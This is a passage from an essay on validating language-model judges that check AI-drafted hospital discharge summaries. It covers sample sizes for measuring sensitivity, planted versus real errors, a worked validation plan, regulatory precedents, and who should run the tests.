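| Unseen data | Use drafts from hospitals that no developer has worked with | No overlap with development data | EMA |
| Revalidation | Rerun stored real errors after any change | Sensitivity falls by no more than 5 points | Illustrative |
| Human audit | Clinicians read a random sample of drafts that the judge passed | 500 a year for a hospital with 10,000 drafts | Illustrative |

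The first two requirements make clear which judge and which documents a result covers, since accuracy varies with both.

The proposed standard requires more independence than the liver precedent did. PathAI built the tool, ran the studies and chose its panel of pathologists partly based on their earlier work for the company. The stricter rule seems right for language-model judges, because they tend to make the same mistakes as the products they grade.

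Serious errors need a separate count because minor errors are far more common. A judge that caught most of the minor ones could reach a high overall sensitivity and still miss a wrong warfarin dose. Sensitivity is harder to estimate for each patient group. If a test contains 250 serious errors, a group that makes up 10% of patients will contribute about 25. At 80% sensitivity, the margin of error is about 16 percentage points either way. The 15-point mark is loose for this reason, and the Apple study had the same problem with its 36 ablation patients.

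The liver tool's 85% agreement goal would be useless for repeated runs, because a judge that flags 3.77% of drafts at random would agree with itself on 93% of drafts from one run to the next. It would pass nearly all of them both times, so the test has to measure agreement only on the flagged drafts.

The liver tool's kappa margin is also a poor fit. Suppose 1% of drafts contain a serious error and the judge has 80% sensitivity and 97% specificity, as in the earlier examples. Its kappa with the panel would be 0.32. A doctor who caught 85% of the errors and wrongly flagged 0.5% of the good drafts would have a kappa of 0.72, so the judge would fall well outside the margin. But almost all of the gap comes from false alarms, which may matter little if the judge only picks drafts for someone to read. For that use, it makes more sense to compare sensitivity directly and count false alarms as workload.

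For unseen data, PathAI's approach is a good model to follow, since it tested its locked tool on samples from trials of other drugs.

The existing system handles revalidation least well. PathAI sorts changes to its tool into minor and major, and only major ones require it to validate the tool again. The EMA has no procedure for updating a qualification, so companies have to document even minor changes in each drug application that relies on the tool, and a major change may require repeating the whole qualification process. That might be tolerable for software that changes once a year, but a judge whose vendor replaces the underlying model every few months needs a less burdensome test that can be repeated. A stored set of real errors would provide one, but it can't show whether new kinds of errors have appeared, so clinicians still have to read drafts that the judge passed.

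### How many errors a test needs

Sensitivity is the hardest of these requirements to test, because it can only be measured on drafts that contain errors. To estimate it within five points either way, with 95% confidence, the number of errors needed is:

number of errors = 1.96² × sensitivity × (1 − sensitivity) / 0.05²

| True sensitivity | Real serious errors needed | Random drafts to read if 1% have one |
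|---|---|---|
| 90% | 139 | 13,900 |
| 80% | 246 | 24,600 |
| 50% | 385 | 38,500 |

If two clinicians each spend five minutes on a draft, 24,600 drafts would take 4,100 hours, or more than two years of full-time work for one person. Estimating the judge's catch rate separately for each type of error would take even longer. If omissions are 60% of serious errors and the judge catches about half of them, estimating its catch rate for omissions to within five percentage points would require 64,200 drafts.

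Showing that a judge's sensitivity is above a pass mark can take fewer real errors than estimating that sensitivity precisely. PathAI took this approach when it tested the coloured overlays that point pathologists to features on a slide. It assumed that the overlays would succeed 95% of the time and wanted to show that they beat 85%. That required 115 image frames for a 90% chance of passing and 138 for a 95% chance, and PathAI used 160. But if a judge's true sensitivity is 90% and the pass mark is 80%, a 90% chance of passing takes about 140 real errors, which means checking about 14,000 random drafts if one in 100 contains an error.

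Planting errors is much quicker than finding them. Researchers could delete one important fact from each of 385 good summaries, and two clinicians could confirm in about 64 hours that each deletion would be serious. Researchers can also choose which errors to plant, including ones too rare to find by chance.

Planted errors can be easier to spot than real ones, however. If someone deletes the line about a follow-up scan, the rest of the summary still mentions the suspicious shadow that made the scan necessary. The drafting tool might have left out the scan because it missed the shadow, in which case nothing in the draft looks odd. A test set full of planted errors also makes false alarms seem rare. If half the drafts have an error, 96% of the flags from the judge in the earlier examples will be correct, compared with about 21% in normal use.

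Planted errors are therefore useful for rejecting a judge but are weak evidence for approving one. Suppose a judge catches 90% of the planted errors but only 42 of 60 real ones. Its sensitivity to real errors is about 70% (95% confidence interval roughly 57% to 80%), so the planted errors were clearly too easy.

### A plan for the discharge-summary judge

Suppose the maker of the discharge-summary tool wants to use its judge to report the share of drafts with a serious error. The figures in this plan are invented.

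1. The maker writes the context of use: one version of the judge, for English summaries that the tool drafts for adults leaving medical and surgical wards. It fixes the pass marks and has an outside group run the study.
2. The group plants 400 serious errors, including at least 150 omissions, in good summaries. If the judge catches less than 80% of any type, the study stops. The best omission detector that Fox and colleagues built caught 37%, so most current judges would probably fail here, at little cost.
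3. The group collects 25,000 real drafts from several hospitals, together with the versions that doctors signed.
4. Two clinicians read selected drafts without seeing the judge's verdicts, and a third settles disagreements.
5. The judge scores the same drafts five times, and clinicians from outside the panel each read some of them alone for comparison.

The signed versions greatly reduce the reading time for step 4. Suppose doctors corrected a fact in 1,500 of the 25,000 drafts, and the panel reads all of those plus a random 2,000 of the other 23,500. With two readers spending five minutes each per draft, the 3,500 drafts take about 580 hours. The panel finds 175 serious errors among the corrected drafts and six among the others. Scaling the six up to all 23,500 (6 × 23,500 / 2,000) gives an estimate of about 70 serious errors that the doctors missed.

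The judge caught 149 of the 175 errors that doctors corrected, or 85%. If the maker stopped there, it could report 85% sensitivity with a margin of about five points. But the judge caught only three of the six errors that doctors had missed. Weighting the two groups gives:

sensitivity = (149 + 3 × 11.75) / (175 + 6 × 11.75) = 75%

The confidence interval runs very roughly from 60% to 90%, because the estimate depends heavily on six errors. The judge fails the 80% mark, and the maker still needs a large sample despite the shortcut. Errors that doctors already catch are easy to find, but the maker can learn little from them about the errors that would reach patients.

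The same readings also give the figure the maker originally wanted, the share of drafts with a serious error. It is 0.98%, with a range from about 0.8% to 1.3%. An estimate based on the judge's flags and corrected for the judge's mistakes would be uncertain by about one percentage point either way, even with specificity measured on 2,000 drafts. The maker should therefore publish the clinicians' figure for the version it tested. The judge is only worth having for later versions and other hospitals, where the maker doesn't want to pay for another 580 hours of reading.

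### How much proof each use needs

The lowest-stakes use of an automated judge is to choose which drafts clinicians read, in addition to the signing doctor's normal check. If the judge is poor, the hospital wastes some reading time. A reasonable illustrative threshold is for flagged drafts to be at least five times as likely as random ones to contain a serious error. The judge in the earlier examples would pass easily, because 21% of its flagged drafts contain one, against 1% of all drafts. A clinician could roughly check this by reading 100 flagged drafts, which would take about eight hours. The hospital should hide the judge's verdict when a draft passes, because a doctor who sees "no errors found" may skip the check.

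To support a claim to a regulator or buyer, the maker needs the full plan, including real errors from its own product. It should report the judge's figure next to the clinicians', with the range for each. A judge that fails the 80% mark could still support a claim that errors have not become much more common since the last version, as long as clinicians keep reading a random sample.

Replacing clinicians with an automated judge would require the most proof. The judge alone would have to catch as many serious errors as the judge and clinicians together, and as many omissions. Suppose clinicians catch 70% of serious errors and the judge catches 80%. If their misses are independent, together they catch 94%, so removing the clinicians would raise the number of missed errors from 6 in 100 to 20.

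Neither precedent went that far. The FDA did not allow the watch to be used for primary endpoints, and the EMA let AIM-NASH replace a panel but still required one pathologist. Ordinary software that compares each dose with the prescription could probably replace a person in that one check, because there is a definite right answer and the maker can test the software exhaustively.

### Who should run the tests?

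Sponsors know their products best and can start immediately, but they also want to pass. Under the FDA's proposals, they would name the adjudicators in their test plan, according to Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026). Fixing the plan in advance doesn't stop them from choosing a panel likely to favor them.

According to Wilson Sonsini, independent third parties might hold test data, run parts of the assessment, supply expert adjudicators or develop tools for the FDA to qualify. One model the agency mentions is its Accreditation Scheme for Conformity Assessment, in which accredited laboratories test devices against recognised standards. This would suit automated evaluators quite well, but no recognised standard for them exists yet.

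The obvious objection to this plan is its cost. If clinicians charge $150 an hour, the 580 hours of reading would cost about $87,000, before the laboratory's fees. A large company could easily afford this, but a small one might have to pay it for every product. Laboratories could spread some of the cost by validating a judge once for many customers, though each customer would still have to test it on its own product's errors. Still, if a company skips the reading because it can't afford it, it is asking hospitals to accept a safety figure that nobody has properly checked.

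Independent laboratories have conflicts of interest too. If sponsors choose and pay them, a laboratory with a reputation for failing products will lose business. People have the same worry about notified bodies in Europe. A regulator could reduce the problem by assigning laboratories to sponsors and requiring the laboratories to publish failures as well as passes. Companies would dislike these rules, but without them the laboratories may not be very independent.

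Regulators could do the testing themselves, since they have no financial interest in the result and can compel companies to hand over a product, but the FDA is unlikely to have enough clinicians to grade thousands of drafts for every application. Its staff would be better used to hold a sealed set of real errors and check laboratories against it from time to time. A university could build the set, as the University of California, San Francisco did with the arrhythmia database that the FDA qualified. Hospital records are harder to share than heart traces, so the testers might have to run each judge inside the hospitals' own systems. They would also have to replace cases regularly, because companies learn something about the set from every result.

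### Judging the judge

A more basic objection is that validation never ends. If a model has to check the drafting tool, something has to check that model, and so on. Innolitics' proposal to have a second model check the first has this problem.

Adding more models helps less than it seems to and doesn't answer the objection. Suppose two judges each miss 20% of serious errors. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss only 4%. At the correlation of 0.42 that *Agreement Overstates Evidence* found between leading judges, both would miss about 11%. A third or fourth model from the same group would help even less, and each would add false alarms.

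People can check an automated judge by reading the draft and the patient's record themselves, without relying on the judge. Measurement in general works this way. Apple checked its watch against an electrocardiogram patch that had its own FDA clearance. The patch had needed testing too, but a chain of checks only has to reach something that people have good independent reason to trust.

The harder version of the objection is that clinicians' judgements aren't a secure standard either, because even a panel can share blind spots. For some errors, though, records provide a check that doesn't depend on opinion. The pharmacy's records show what dose the patient actually received, and the booking system shows whether anyone arranged the scan. A validation study could use such records wherever they exist and keep the panel for questions of judgement, such as whether an omission was serious. An automated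 judge that missed wrong doses the pharmacy later corrected would fail, however high its kappa with the panel.
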